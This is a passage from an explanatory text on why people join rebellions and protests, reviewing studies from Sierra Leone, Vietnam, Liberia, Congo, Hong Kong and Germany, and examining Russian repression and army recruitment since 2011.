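*Who Fights?* compared combatants with non-combatants, adjusting statistically for other differences between them. Poverty and lack of schooling made people more likely to join both the RUF and the CDF, which was defending the government. If poverty led people to fight because they blamed the state, as the grievance explanation holds, it should have made them more likely to join only the RUF.

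Humphreys and Weinstein suggested that poor and uneducated people may be more open to violence in general, or easier for leaders to manipulate. Such people may also have had less income to give up by fighting. Abduction is another possible explanation, because poor families are less able to flee when armed men approach, and rebels abduct people regardless of the victims' views of the government.

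Grievance could still have mattered if people blamed different groups for their poverty, but then a researcher could not predict from poverty alone which side someone would choose. A farmer whose home the RUF had burned had good reason to fight the RUF, and more than three-quarters of CDF members had fled their homes before they joined.

The evidence for selective incentives looks stronger. People who were offered money or diamonds were about six times as likely to join the RUF as people who were not. But recruiters can only make offers to people they meet, so an offer may partly be a sign that the RUF had already reached someone's village. The RUF may also have promised rewards to captives to stop them from running away. In either case, the comparison would overstate how many people joined for the reward.

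Among volunteers, having friends in a group made joining more likely, as it did among Freedom Summer applicants. Volunteers also tended to believe they would be safer inside the group than outside it. The survey supports all three explanations to some extent, but most of the rebels were abducted.

### A gun as a selective incentive

A rebel's threat to kill anyone who refuses to join is what Olson called a negative selective incentive, and it works even on people who oppose the cause.

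The ordinary citizen in Tullock's calculation expects to lose 17,000 by joining a revolt that has a 20% chance of winning and offers no private reward. Suppose a recruiter threatens a punishment equivalent to a loss of 40,000, with a 50% chance of carrying it out. Refusing now means an expected loss of 20,000, which is 3,000 worse than joining, so the threat solves the free-rider problem without making the public good more valuable.

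When armed men carry someone away, that person makes no decision about joining. The theory applies only afterwards, when the captive has to choose between obeying and trying to escape. In the RUF, food and drugs may have helped to keep people from leaving, along with the threat of punishment.

Coercion cannot explain who first took up arms. Humphreys and Weinstein think that a small group of educated people may have formed the RUF's core, and that the average education of its fighters fell throughout the war. The first-mover problem therefore applied to a few founders, who could hope for power and perhaps for diamonds. Once they had enough armed followers to raid villages, they no longer needed most of their recruits to want a revolution.

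### When staying at home is dangerous

Tullock's calculation also assumes that people who stay out of a revolt are safe. Kalyvas and Kocher (2007), in *How "Free" Is Free Riding in Civil Wars?*, argue that this is often false in guerrilla wars. Guerrillas hide among civilians, so soldiers who cannot identify them may attack people because of their age, sex or village. The guerrillas may have safe houses, escape training and warnings of raids, while an innocent person may see no reason to run. If staying at home is as dangerous as fighting, a person who stays out gets no free ride.

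Their main evidence comes from the Phoenix Program, in which American and South Vietnamese forces tried to identify secret agents of the Vietcong, the communist guerrillas, and capture or kill them. Its records name 73,697 suspects. From 1971, officials marked a suspect as "confirmed" if three independent sources, or one they considered irrefutable, had identified that person as an agent. The table shows what happened to suspects from then on.

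| Outcome | Confirmed suspects (8,079) | Unconfirmed suspects (50,889) |
|---|---|---|
| Killed | 4.5% | 20.3% |
| Captured | 1.3% | 32.2% |
| Defected | 0.2% | 15.3% |
| Still at large | 93.9% | 32.1% |

People with less evidence against them were more than four times as likely to die. Kalyvas and Kocher think this is because most confirmed suspects were real agents who knew how to hide, whereas many of the others were innocent. They estimate that the programme killed or captured at least 38 innocent people for every real agent.

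To reach this figure, they assume that confirmation did not change the chance of being caught for either a real agent or an innocent person. They also make a stronger assumption about how innocent people were divided between the two columns. The general conclusion holds without this second assumption, because the same records still imply at least 12 innocent victims for each agent.

The first assumption matters more. Officials may have needed time to confirm a suspect, so people who were caught quickly may never have been confirmed. Kalyvas and Kocher reply that officials kept collecting information about prisoners, so prisoners should have been confirmed more often than the dead, but they were confirmed less often. This is a good reply, although the records don't include the dates of confirmation, which could settle the matter.

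The larger difficulty is that everyone in the table was already a suspect. A villager deciding whether to join also needs to know how likely they are to become one. Suppose the list included half of all agents and 1% of other villagers. On Kalyvas and Kocher's middle estimates, the programme caught 1.2% of the agents on its list and 86% of the innocent people on it. An agent's overall risk would then be 0.6% and another villager's 0.86%. If the list included only 0.5% of other villagers, their risk would fall to 0.43%, and staying out would be safer. Nobody knows the true percentages, and Kalyvas and Kocher acknowledge that they cannot tell from the data who was safer overall.

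They therefore turn to the Argolid, a region of southern Greece, where they could count deaths among the whole rural population. During a year of fighting under German occupation in 1943–44, about 4.8% of civilian men of military age died, compared with 4% of the local resistance fighters and 4.7% of the militiamen who fought for the Germans. These figures show that the risks were similar, but not that fighting was safer, because the two armed groups had only about 800 local members between them and five more deaths would have reversed the result.

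Similar risks for fighters and civilians are enough to weaken Tullock's argument. If fighting adds no danger, a weak motive such as anger, friendship or better food may persuade someone to join. If staying out is more dangerous, the puzzle is why not everyone joins. Kalyvas and Kocher answer that guerrillas often have few weapons and can turn people away. Protection is then a benefit for members only, like the Viet Minh's help in court. As punishment, the Vietcong made people who evaded its taxes stay in hamlets that the government was shelling.

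Guerrillas gain this advantage only if they can protect people. Kalyvas and Kocher note that civilians in Guatemala and Peru switched to the government's side when the guerrillas failed to protect them. Their argument also does not apply to conventional wars, where civilians can move away from the front, or to protests like those in Leipzig, where people could reduce their risk by staying indoors.

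The idea that people join armed groups for safety fits many of the volunteers in Sierra Leone. One told the interviewers, "I joined the CDF because I wanted to protect my body from bullets". But the survey could not include fighters who had joined for safety and been killed, so it may make joining for that reason look wiser than it was.

### Paying men not to fight

Interviews after a war cannot show what people would have done in different circumstances. *Can employment reduce lawlessness and rebellion?* (Blattman and Annan, 2014) reports an experiment on this question in neighbouring Liberia. The experiment included 1,123 men. About three-quarters were former fighters, and many lived near illegal mines and occupied rubber plantations. A randomly selected group were offered several months of training in farming, with counselling and about $125 worth of tools and supplies.

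Just over a year after the training, war broke out in Côte d'Ivoire, and recruiters began looking for Liberian mercenaries. The interviewers asked about 12 signs of direct involvement, such as attending a secret recruitment meeting or planning to move towards the border. Men who had taken part in the programme reported 24% fewer of these than the comparison group. About 8% of the comparison group said they would go for $1,000, and the programme roughly halved that share.

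Some men had chosen to raise pigs or poultry, but the animals never arrived, so the organisers promised them cash instead. Recruitment activity appears to have fallen most among these men, who risked missing the payment if they left their villages. The promise in effect gave them a selective incentive to stay at home. This result is less certain than the main one, because the men themselves had chosen animals and the difference between the two groups was only marginally significant.

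The war ended quickly, and as far as Blattman and Annan know, none of the men went to fight. The experiment therefore measured only the interest in fighting that the men reported, and they might have wanted to please the organisers. Blattman and Annan argue that men trying to please would also have claimed to be less aggressive, since the counselling had stressed this, but the men did not. Innovations for Poverty Action (2025) nevertheless considers the causal evidence on reintegrating former fighters too limited to support strong recommendations.

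Olson's and Tullock's theories also explain mercenary work easily. A Liberian had little stake in who governed Côte d'Ivoire, so pay was the obvious reason to go. The experiment shows that a better living at home can compete with a recruiter's money, but it does not show that it can deter people who want to fight for a cause.

### Joining to protect a village

*Social Origins of Militias* (Marchais, Mugaruka and colleagues, 2024), a newer study, covers people with more at stake. It examines villages in the eastern Democratic Republic of the Congo that became much less safe when the state suddenly withdrew its forces. Villagers set up chapters of a militia whose name means "Outraged Citizens", and their communities supported it against the armed groups attacking them. Marchais and colleagues found that social motives increased membership far more than private economic ones did. Many people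 wanted to protect their community, and some also wanted status within it.

Status is a selective incentive, but the wish to protect others is not, and it resembles the moral motives Wood found in El Salvador. A few dozen defenders may also noticeably improve one village's security, so free riding should be less of a problem there than in a national revolt.

*The Forging of a Rebel* (Marchais, Mugaruka and colleagues, 2021), an earlier version of the research, used the histories of 1,537 households between 1990 and 2013. It found that attacks on a household made its members more likely to join a militia, but only where state forces were absent. Incomes outside armed groups would have had to rise about 18-fold to offset this effect. No household is likely to have experienced such a rise, so the figure is an extrapolation and a poor guide to how much money would keep someone at home. Still,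 it suggests that an extra $12 a month, roughly what the Liberian programme added to men's earnings, would do little to stop someone whose family had been attacked from joining.

Why fighters join can also affect whether they stay. *True Believers, Deserters, and Traitors* (2015), a survey of former fighters in Colombia, found that those who had joined for ideological reasons were less likely to desert overall, but more likely to leave or change sides if their group departed from its principles. Those who had joined for economic reasons were less likely to desert when they could loot. Political teaching also made them less likely to demobilise or defect to the paramilitaries, so people who enlist for private rewards may later find other reasons to stay.

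## Hong Kong, 2016: does a large turnout attract or deter?

People thinking of joining a march in a large city have to guess how many others will come, whereas members of a village militia can see how many of their neighbours have joined. Theories of protest disagree about how that guess affects the decision to march. Expecting a big crowd should deter people if protest is a free-rider problem, because they can leave the work to others, but encourage them if it is an assurance game, in which people want to take part once they believe enough others will.

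In a strict prisoner's dilemma, a person's guess about how many others will take part makes no difference to their choice. Each of Hume's neighbours loses the same amount by digging, whether or not the other digs. A large turnout deters people only when extra help becomes less useful as more people give it. Suppose a march will succeed if 50,000 people attend. One more marcher might matter if about 50,000 people are coming, but would hardly matter if 200,000 are. People's decisions are then strategic substitutes, whereas in an assurance game, as in the threshold models of the Leipzig marches, they are strategic complements.

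By 2016 most formal models of protest assumed complementarity, meaning that people are more likely to join a protest when they expect more others to join. A review article that year stated that complementarity "characterizes mass protests". There was little evidence either way, because researchers had usually studied movements after they succeeded, when people could no longer reliably say what turnout they had expected.

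### Telling students how many classmates planned to march

Turnout at Hong Kong's annual 1 July march could affect policy. In 2003 about half a million people marched against a national security bill, and the government withdrew it. *Protests as Strategic Games* (Cantoni, Yang and colleagues, 2019) used the 2016 march to test how expected turnout affects whether people attend.

A week before the march, the researchers asked undergraduates at one university whether they planned to go. They also asked them to guess what share of the other participants in the study planned to go and what share would go. A guess within two percentage points of the truth earned a HK$10 bonus. The true share planning to go was 17%, counting students who were unsure but thought they were more likely than not to go. The day before the march, the researchers gave this figure to a random two-thirds of the students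 and asked everyone to guess the turnout again. Two weeks after the march, they asked who had gone. In all, 1,234 students completed the three surveys.

The figure raised expected attendance by about 4.5 points among students who had guessed too low and lowered it by about 9.5 points among those who had guessed too high, compared with similar students who had not received the figure.

| First guess of how many planned to go | Received the 17% figure? | Students | Said they marched |
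|---|---|---|---|
| Too low (about 8% on average) | No | 288 | 10 (3.5%) |
| Too low | Yes | 585 | 8 (1.4%) |
| Too high (about 36% on average) | No | 113 | 1 (0.9%) |
| Too high | Yes | 248 | 18 (7.3%) |

Students who learned that more classmates planned to march than they had thought became 2.1 percentage points less likely to go. Those who learned that fewer planned to march became 6.4 points more likely to go. Both results point to decisions to protest being strategic substitutes. Across all students, Cantoni and colleagues estimate that each extra point of expected turnout made a student about 0.55 points less likely to march.

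### How much can 37 marchers prove?

Only 37 students, or 3%, said they had marched. The effect on students who had guessed too low was only marginally significant. The effect on those who had guessed too high was larger, but its size is uncertain because just one of the 113 who did not receive the figure marched. If five more of them had, the effect would have been about 2 points instead of 6.4. The direction of the effect is more certain. If the figure had made no difference, about six of the 19 marchers who had guessed too high would be expected to come from the group that did not receive it, and chance would produce one or none less than 1% of the time.

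The march was also much smaller than students expected. On average, they had predicted that about 155,000 people across the city would take part, but 26,000 came. Cantoni and colleagues suggest that turnout was low partly because the bookseller due to lead the march withdrew that morning, fearing for his safety. Mainland authorities had previously arrested him. The 17% figure therefore accurately described students' plans but poorly predicted what they did. This does not undermine the experiment, because it tests how people respond to their beliefs, even mistaken ones.

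Students reported their own attendance, and some might have been afraid to admit they had marched. To check, the researchers compared direct answers to sensitive questions with answers from a method that concealed each student's view. About 47% openly supported independence for Hong Kong, and concealment made no significant difference. Concealment raised only support for political violence, from 22% to about 39%. Joining a peaceful march is less sensitive than supporting independence, so few students probably hid their attendance out of fear. This check is less useful for detecting students who falsely said they had gone. But students who wanted to please the researchers would probably have been more likely to claim they marched after hearing that many classmates planned to, and the study found the opposite.

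Canen and Chakraborty (2022), in *Choosing The Best Incentives for Belief Elicitation*, raise a subtler objection, about the bonus for accurate guesses. To have the best chance of winning it, a student should name the turnout they think most likely, which can differ from the probability-weighted average of the turnouts they think possible. The two can move in opposite directions. Suppose a student thinks there is a 40% chance that 5% of classmates will march, a 30% chance that 20% will and a 30% chance that 30% will. The most likely turnout is 5% and the average is 17%. After seeing the researchers' figure, the student thinks there is a 60% chance that 10% will march and a 40% chance that 15% will. The most likely turnout has risen to 10%, but the average has fallen to 12%. If the student then stays at home, it will look as if expecting a larger turnout deterred them, when expecting a smaller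 one may have done so.

This could have happened among students who guessed low, since turnout cannot be less than zero and they may have thought it had some chance of being much higher. It is a less natural explanation for the students who guessed high, because their average would have had to rise when they heard that only 17% planned to go. The effect on attendance was also larger among these students.

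The method used to estimate the 0.55 figure also gives more weight to students whose first guess was further from the truth, as *Identifying Causal Effects in Information Provision Experiments* (2023) explains. If two students adjust their beliefs equally readily, one who guessed 47% counts ten times as much as one who guessed 14%.

### Other reasons to avoid a large march

Even if a large expected turnout did deter students, free riding is only one of three possible explanations that Cantoni and colleagues offer. Under this explanation, students thought of a respectable turnout as a public good that others would provide without them. In support of this, students who scored higher on altruism and reciprocity were more likely to march, even among students with similar political views.

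Students may also have feared that a large march would provoke the police. In the survey, they thought that a bigger protest was more likely to succeed but also more likely to end in a violent crackdown. Suppose a crackdown injures 500 people whatever the size of the crowd. If a march of 10,000 has a 1% chance of provoking one, each marcher's risk of injury is 0.05%. If a march of 100,000 has a 20% chance, the risk doubles to 0.1%. If the police are certain to attack either march, the larger crowd is safer because the injuries are spread over more people, as in the Iranian example. Fear of injury can therefore make decisions substitutes under a government that tolerates small protests and complements under one that tolerates none.

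The third explanation is that attending a small march is a stronger sign of commitment. Among the students who marched, those who had learned that turnout would be lower than they had thought had friends who opposed the government more strongly. When the researchers asked 59 people why they had joined the 2017 march, 27 said that political activity was an important part of their identity, and 28 said they believed the march would produce political change. A small turnout makes marching more rewarding for someone who marches to show commitment, whether or not it helps the cause.

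### Right-wing rallies and climate strikes in Germany

In *Strategic Interdependence in Political Movements and Countermovements*, Hager, Hensel and colleagues (2019) studied two rallies held by the right-wing party Alternative für Deutschland (AfD), in Berlin in 2018 and Erfurt in 2019, and the left-wing counter-rallies. They recruited 1,464 supporters of the two sides through Facebook advertisements and showed each person a randomly chosen high or low expert forecast of turnout for their own side's rally, and another for the opposing one. In Berlin, the high forecast was 10,000 people and the low forecast was 5,000.

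| Supporters | Effect of the higher forecast for their own rally on the share certain to attend |
|---|---|
| Right-wing | Down 6.1 percentage points |
| Left-wing | Up 5.8 percentage points |

Neither side responded significantly to the forecast for its opponents. The design avoids one weakness of the Hong Kong experiment, because everyone received a forecast and the comparison does not depend on what participants had guessed beforehand. But these figures measure what people said they would do, and far more Hong Kong students planned to march than actually marched.

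Hager and colleagues think the difference between the two sides was social. The left-wing supporters knew more people who had been to rallies, and they were more likely to say they enjoyed rallies. They may therefore have expected better company in a larger crowd. This is plausible, but the two groups also differed in other ways, including age, and their friendships and tastes were not randomly assigned.

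Other work by the same team suggests that social ties also matter within a single party. *Political Activists as Free-Riders* (Hager, Hensel and colleagues, 2019) reports a field experiment with party canvassers. On average, their efforts were strategic substitutes, meaning that canvassers did less when they expected others to do more, but this was not true of those with stronger social ties to the party. The team's 2025 paper, *Political Activists are Not Driven by Instrumental Motives*, reports two more field experiments. If its title is right, free riding may be a poor explanation of what activists do, since people who are not trying to affect the result have no reason to ask whether others will achieve it without them.

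The German climate strike of 20 September 2019 provides a larger test of actual attendance. *Free-Riding for Future* (Jarke-Neuert, Perino and Schwickert, 2021) used a design like the Hong Kong one with 1,510 adults in Berlin, Hamburg, Munich and Cologne. Two-thirds learned what share of participants in their city planned to go (32.5% to 36.7%). For each extra point of turnout they expected, people became about 0.67 points less likely to attend, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.3 to 1.1. In all, 166 people (about 11%) said they had gone, so the result depends less on a handful of marchers than in Hong Kong. However, participants reported their attendance 11 weeks later, and the information changed their expectations by only about 5 points, so the effect of a much larger change is uncertain.

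Without random assignment, all these studies could have suggested the opposite. In Hong Kong, about 26% of the students who overestimated their classmates' plans intended to march, compared with 14% of those who underestimated them. In Germany, AfD supporters were more likely to plan to attend if they expected a big rally, and climate protesters expected higher turnout than people who stayed at home. Keen supporters may assume that others are keen too. Surveys in which protesters say they expected large crowds, such as those taken after the Leipzig marches, are therefore weak evidence that they came because they expected a crowd.

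Some evidence from other countries supports complements. Besides González's study of peer influence in Chile, Jarke-Neuert and colleagues cite research by Manacorda and Tesei, which found that mobile phone coverage in Africa increased protest during economic downturns. Cantoni and colleagues point out that studies of this kind cannot separate the effect of expecting a larger turnout from the effect of other things people learn from those around them, such as where to meet. The experiment that paid students to march also suggested that friends and strangers may have different effects. Students in the 2016 study probably already knew whether their close friends would march, so they mainly learned about other people from the 17% figure.

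### Easy goals and hard ones

In Shadmehr's model, the same calculation can produce substitutes or complements. Nobody receives a private reward, and a protest succeeds if enough people join. A citizen's help matters only when the others are exactly one person short.

Suppose there are *N* other citizens, each of whom joins with probability *p*, and the citizen is decisive if exactly a fraction *q* of them join. The chance of this is the number of ways to choose *qN* people out of *N*, multiplied by:

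*p*^(*qN*) × (1 − *p*)^((1 − *q*)*N*)

This chance is highest when *p* equals *q*. In a group of 11 people, *N* is 10. A person is decisive if exactly two others join when an easy goal needs three participants, or if exactly eight others join when a hard goal needs nine.

| Chance that each other person joins | Chance of being decisive, easy goal | Chance of being decisive, hard goal |
|---|---|---|
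| 20% | 30% | Less than 0.01% |
| 40% | 12% | 1% |
| 60% | 1% | 12% |
| 80% | Less than 0.01% | 30% |

If success is worth 100 to this person and joining costs 10, they should join for the easy goal when the others are 20% likely to join, because 30% of 100 is more than 10. At 60% they should stay at home and let the others do it. For the hard goal, they should stay at home at 20%, when the cause looks hopeless, and join at 60%.

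Shadmehr uses this to explain why Hong Kong differed from Iran in 1978. The 2016 march was meant to denounce corruption and build support for opposition parties before an election, and a modest crowd could help with that. The Iranians wanted to bring down a strong regime, so each extra marcher made the next one more useful.

The explanation is appealing, but the dividing line in the model is surprisingly high. Protesting is a greater burden for some people than for others, and if these differences follow a symmetrical bell curve, decisions are complements only when success needs more than half the population. The Iranian marches of December 1978 and the Leipzig march of 9 October 1989 both fell well short of that. The model fits them better if *N* includes only people who would consider protesting, but then someone has to decide who counts. A protest's goal can be just as hard to define.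 Stopping climate change is an enormous task, but a single climate strike may aim only for a respectable turnout. The difficulty of the goal also doesn't easily explain why left-wing and right-wing Germans reacted differently to turnout forecasts for similar rallies.

### Why a small concern for others may be enough

The table assumes that a citizen knows how likely the others are to join. In Shadmehr's full model, citizens don't know this, because each person's cost depends partly on a shared factor, such as how harshly the police will act. An undecided citizen knows their own cost but not how typical it is. In the simplest version of the model, they consider every turnout from 0 to 100% equally likely.

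The chance of being decisive comes from an argument that goes back to the 18th-century mathematician Thomas Bayes. Each of the 11 people gets a random number between 0 and 1. The undecided citizen's number represents the unknown rate of joining, and everyone with a lower number joins. If the citizen's number is 0.3, for example, each of the others has a 30% chance of joining. For the easy goal, the citizen is decisive if exactly two people have lower numbers, which makes the citizen's number the third smallest of the 11. The citizen's number is equally likely to be in any position, so the chance is 1/11. For the hard goal, the citizen's number must be the ninth smallest, and the chance is again 1/11.

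With *N* other citizens, the chance of being decisive is 1/(*N* + 1), which is roughly inversely proportional to the population. With a million others it is about one in a million, as in the example of Tullock's calculation. Tullock's conclusion follows if people count only their own gain. But if they also value other people's gains, the total at stake grows with the population as fast as the chance of being decisive shrinks.

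Let *b*₀ be what success is worth to the citizen personally, and *b*₁ the value they place on each other person's gain. The expected benefit of joining is:

(*b*₀ + *b*₁ × *N*) / (*N* + 1)

As *N* grows, this approaches *b*₁. Suppose a new government is worth 100,000 to the citizen, who values the same gain to each stranger at 1% of that, or 1,000. Joining is then worth about 1,000 whether there are a million other people or 100 million. With a million, the citizen's own gain adds only 0.10 to that value.

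That is plenty for the legal march described earlier, which took an afternoon worth 50. Someone would join it even if they valued a stranger's gain at only 0.05% of their own. It is not enough for a revolt that costs 17,000, which they would join only if they valued each stranger's gain at 17% or more. A little concern for others can therefore explain a peaceful march in a large country, but a dangerous revolt requires a lot of concern or an additional motive.

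Derek Parfit had already observed that a tiny chance of helping millions of people can be worth taking. Shadmehr adds a reason why this chance should fall no faster than the population grows, but his argument depends on what people believe about one another. If costs have no shared component, citizens can predict the rate of joining almost exactly. With a million others and half of them needed, the chance of being decisive is about 1 in 1,250 if each is exactly 50% likely to join, but practically zero if each is 49% likely. The argument therefore works best when the outcome is uncertain. Someone who is sure that almost nobody will join has little reason to join, however much they care about their fellow citizens.

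In a version of the model where people have some prior idea of how costly protest will be, a stronger regime can be more likely to fall. When a revolt needs more participants, people may think their own help is more likely to matter, and enough of them may join to outweigh the regime's extra strength. A weak government may survive because everyone leaves the protesting to others. This happens only under certain assumptions, and Shadmehr illustrates it with a numerical example rather than a historical case.

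### When each game applies

Cantoni and colleagues do not claim that protests are always games of substitutes, and they warn that the effect could differ, or even reverse, at another level of turnout in the same march. They expect substitutes mainly in long-running movements under governments that allow some dissent. Such a movement can survive and win smaller concessions with a moderate turnout, and there will be another march if this one disappoints. They expect complements in a single confrontation that will either topple a dictator or end in defeat, and in countries where any protest is illegal. In those countries, a crackdown is almost certain, and a larger crowd mainly reduces the risk to each person.

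By that reasoning, the Leipzig marches of 1989 belong with the complements, although they took place every week. They also show how the game can change during a movement. By early November, when hundreds of thousands were marching and the danger had largely passed, a resident could stay home knowing the crowd would be huge anyway.

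## Russia since 2011: rewards for loyalty and removal of organisers

The students in the Hong Kong experiments risked little by marching, whatever turnout they expected. A ruler can give people more to lose by rewarding loyalty and penalising protest. Russia's government has done both since the mass protests of 2011–12, and has also broken up the organisations that could organise protests.

Those protests followed a parliamentary election in December 2011 that many Russians considered fraudulent. The first drew 5,000 to 7,000 people, according to de Vogel in *20 years under Putin*, and the protests grew into the largest demonstrations since the fall of the Soviet Union.

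### Why state employees stayed away

Many observers saw the protests as a revolt of Russia's growing middle class, much of which worked for the government. Carnegie Endowment's *How the Moscow Protests Reveal a Schism in Russia's Middle Class* (2019) conservatively estimates that the state's share of GDP grew from 31% in 2000 to 44% in 2017. In *Reevaluating the Middle-Class Protest Paradigm*, Rosenfeld (2017) asked whether people who depended on the state for a living were less likely to protest.

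The Levada Center, an independent pollster, interviewed people at four Moscow demonstrations between December 2011 and January 2013, choosing them at fixed intervals in the crowd. Only the last two surveys, with 1,130 respondents, recorded whether people worked for the state. Rosenfeld compared these protesters with a 2009 survey of nearly 34,000 Russians, at least 500 of them in Moscow. Some people in the 2009 survey may later have protested, so Rosenfeld adapted a method from epidemiology that allows for this.

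Each figure in the table is a group's share of the protesters divided by its share of Moscow's population. A figure of 1 means the group protested in proportion to its size.

| | Employed by the state | Not employed by the state |
|---|---|---|
| Middle class | 1.18 | 2.13 |
| Everyone else | 0.19 | 0.76 |

Middle-class Muscovites outside the state sector were almost twice as overrepresented among the protesters as those inside it. The gap remained after Rosenfeld allowed for age, sex and political views. One version of the estimates implies that a state job reduced the odds of protesting by about 40% for middle-class people and by about three-quarters for others. Rosenfeld calculates that another 90,000 people would have turned out if state-sector professionals had protested at the same rate as those in the private sector.

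State employees might have stayed at home because they feared for their jobs, or because people who like the government are more likely to work for it. To separate these explanations, Rosenfeld compared people who probably joined the state sector under Boris Yeltsin, when Russia was at least nominally democratising, with those who joined after Vladimir Putin took over in 2000. If people choose employers that suit their politics, the Yeltsin group should have protested more. It protested only slightly more (0.87 against 0.79) if people started work by 25, and rather more (0.96 against 0.77) if they started by 22. Both groups were still underrepresented among protesters.

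Rosenfeld calls this evidence of pre-existing loyalty "mixed" and thinks fear of losing a job explains the whole pattern better. Middle-class state employees protested much more around retirement age, when they could rely on a pension, though they may also have had more free time. The surveys did not record when anyone had joined the state sector, so Rosenfeld had to infer it from their age. This makes it hard to separate the effect of working for the state from that of belonging to a particular generation.

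There is also some evidence of a difference in outlook, since state employees among the middle-class protesters were less likely than others to identify with the democrats. But a job can change someone's opinions as well as reflect them, and The Conversation's *Backing Putin* reports that middle-class state and private employees have only modestly different values, and that the difference has shrunk since Russia annexed Crimea in 2014. Dependence on the state therefore probably explains a good part of the gap, though Rosenfeld's data cannot show exactly how much.

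The Carnegie Endowment notes that the government can easily get people who depend on the state to attend its own rallies, and can draw others away from a protest with a free music festival. A festival competes with what Tullock called the entertainment value of taking part.

### Paying people to fight

Russia's army offers a much larger private reward. Even committed supporters of the war in Ukraine can free ride by leaving the fighting to others. In September 2022 the government used compulsion, calling up 300,000 men. Protests broke out across the country and hundreds of thousands of people left Russia. Since then the government has relied mainly on paying volunteers.

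Kluge (2026), in *Russian recruitment slows in November, but costs remain high*, estimates recruitment from regional budgets. On 1 December 2026 the average regional bonus for signing a contract was 1.68 million roubles (roughly $20,000), 31% more than a year earlier. The federal government adds 400,000 roubles. About 327,000 people signed contracts in the first eleven months of 2026, 12% fewer than in the same period of 2025. Spending on recruitment rose by 28%, so each recruit cost about 45% more.

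One explanation is that the men most willing to fight for money have already enlisted, so the army has to offer more to the rest. But the bonuses vary widely from place to place and month to month. The Insider's *Russian regions are cutting back on bonus payments for contract soldiers* (2026) reports that Mordovia, a region south-east of Moscow, set its bonus at 3 million roubles on 18 August and had cut it by 15 September. In early November, Meduza's *St. Petersburg cuts military enlistment bonus to 400,000 rubles in second reduction* (2026) reported that St. Petersburg's own payment had fallen to 400,000 roubles. Kluge suggests that some regions are short of money while others may have met their targets. If a region cuts its bonus because it has enough soldiers, we can learn little from the cut about how many men would have enlisted for less.

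The central government also seems unsure how much to pay. On 4 December the defence ministry proposed raising the federal bonus to 600,000 roubles and withdrew the plan within hours, according to Meduza's *Russia's Defense Ministry proposed bigger bonuses for new soldiers* (2026).

A signing bonus has an advantage over the reward for loyalty in Tullock's calculation, which people collect only if the ruler survives. It also reduces the need for another unpopular call-up. But we can't infer individual motives from these figures, since a man may support the war and still refuse to fight without the bonus.

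### Exclusion and other penalties

For people who protest, the government has several penalties short of long imprisonment.

| Penalty | How it works | Whom it threatens most |
|---|---|---|
| Dismissal | A state employer sacks people linked to the opposition | State employees |
| Fines | A 2012 law raised the maximum for an individual to 300,000 roubles, then about $9,000 | People with few savings |
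| "Foreign agent" status | The justice ministry adds a person or organisation to a public register | Journalists, academics and activists |
| Conscription notices | Police hand call-up papers to people they have detained | Men of military age |

In 2021, supporters of the opposition politician Alexei Navalny registered by e-mail on a website calling for his release from prison, and someone leaked the addresses online. The Moscow metro then sacked dozens of employees, some of whom said that managers had found them on the list. They had not attended a protest, so their dismissal showed other state employees that expressing interest in one could be enough to lose a job.

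The original "foreign agent" law of 2012 covered organisations that received foreign money and engaged in politics. Parliament later extended it to individuals, and since December 2022 the justice ministry has needed to find only that someone is under foreign influence. Being put on the register can end a person's career even if they are never imprisoned. People on it must label what they publish and may not teach children. Since March 2025, much of their income from Russian sources has gone into accounts they cannot use until they are removed from the register.

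Police handed out conscription notices during the protests against the 2022 call-up, and the Kremlin's spokesman said this broke no law. Young men who protested therefore risked being sent to war sooner. Women faced this risk much less and were prominent in the protests, but they may have had other reasons to take the lead.

Rosenfeld's comparison is decent evidence that the threat of dismissal keeps people from protesting. There is no equally good study of the other penalties, and one would be hard to do because the government introduced many of them at about the same time.

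### Why the harshest penalty may backfire

In 1985 the economist John Roemer built a model in which it is a mistake for a ruler to threaten protesters with the worst penalty available. Courtois and colleagues describe it as a game between a tsar, who wants to make revolution as unlikely as possible, and a revolutionary called Lenin, who wants the opposite. The tsar first announces what each person will lose if they join a revolution that fails. Lenin then promises a new distribution of income to attract followers.

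Let *p* be the revolution's chance of success, *T* the income that Lenin's followers would take from everyone else, and *P* their combined penalties if they fail. Lenin can offer every follower a better deal than staying at home if:

*p* × *T* > (1 − *p*) × *P*

Higher penalties make this condition harder to meet. But Roemer also assumed that they make people angrier, so that those who do revolt fight harder and *p* rises.

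Suppose a country has six poor people with an income of 10 each, three middle-income people with 30 each and one rich person with 150. Lenin can recruit either the poor alone or the poor and the middle together. If failed rebels face no penalty, the poor have a 15% chance of success and the larger coalition has a 30% chance. Each chance rises steadily with the penalty, by up to 10 percentage points if failed rebels lose their whole income.

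| Share of income that failed rebels lose | Lenin's strongest possible coalition | Chance of revolution |
|---|---|---|
| None | Poor and middle | 30% |
| 50% | Poor and middle | 35% |
| 60% | Poor only | 21% |
| 100% | Poor only | 25% |

With a 60% penalty, the poor and middle-income people together would have a 36% chance of taking 150 from the rich person, an expected gain of 54, and a 64% chance of losing 90, an expected loss of 57.6. The middle-income people therefore stay out. The poor still revolt because they have much to gain and little to lose. Raising the penalty further deters nobody else and makes the poor fight harder, so the tsar does best with a penalty just severe enough to split the coalition.

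Roemer also found that the tsar should impose the harshest penalties on the poor. This result depends on the assumption that penalties make people angrier, which Courtois and colleagues call controversial. If penalties made nobody angrier, the tsar could safely choose the maximum penalty. The Iranian case showed that repression does not always provoke people, so Roemer's assumption does not always hold.

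A government also has a simpler reason to hold back its harshest punishments. If carrying a placard and attacking a police station bring the same sentence, someone who has already carried a placard faces no extra punishment for going further. In 2021 and 2022, Russian courts mostly gave ordinary demonstrators fines or up to 30 days in jail, and kept long prison sentences for organisers and selected critics of the war.

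Roemer's model does not include that difference between organisers and followers. His Lenin has enough charisma to overcome the free-rider problem, and the tsar can penalise Lenin's followers but cannot remove Lenin. A real ruler may find it easier to remove one organiser than to deter thousands of followers.

### The end of Navalny's network

Navalny founded the Anti-Corruption Foundation in 2011 and later built a network of regional offices, about 40 of which remained in early 2021. Their staff were political entrepreneurs in Popkin's sense, since they investigated local officials, trained volunteers and announced when and where to protest.

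In August 2020 Navalny survived poisoning with a nerve agent. Police arrested him when he flew home from Germany on 17 January 2021. The table shows what followed, with detentions counted by the Russian monitoring group OVD-Info.

| Date | What the authorities did | Street protest |
|---|---|---|
| January–February 2021 | Arrested and then imprisoned Navalny | More than 100 towns; about 4,000 detentions on 23 January and over 5,700 on 31 January |
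| April–June 2021 | Had the courts ban his organisations as extremist | A smaller protest on 21 April, with about 1,900 detentions |
| September 2021 | Announced disputed online votes in a parliamentary election | Around a thousand people at a Communist rally in Moscow |
| February–March 2022 | Invaded Ukraine and made "false information" about the army punishable by up to 15 years | More than 15,000 detentions in a month |
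| September 2022 | Called up 300,000 men | More than 2,000 detentions |

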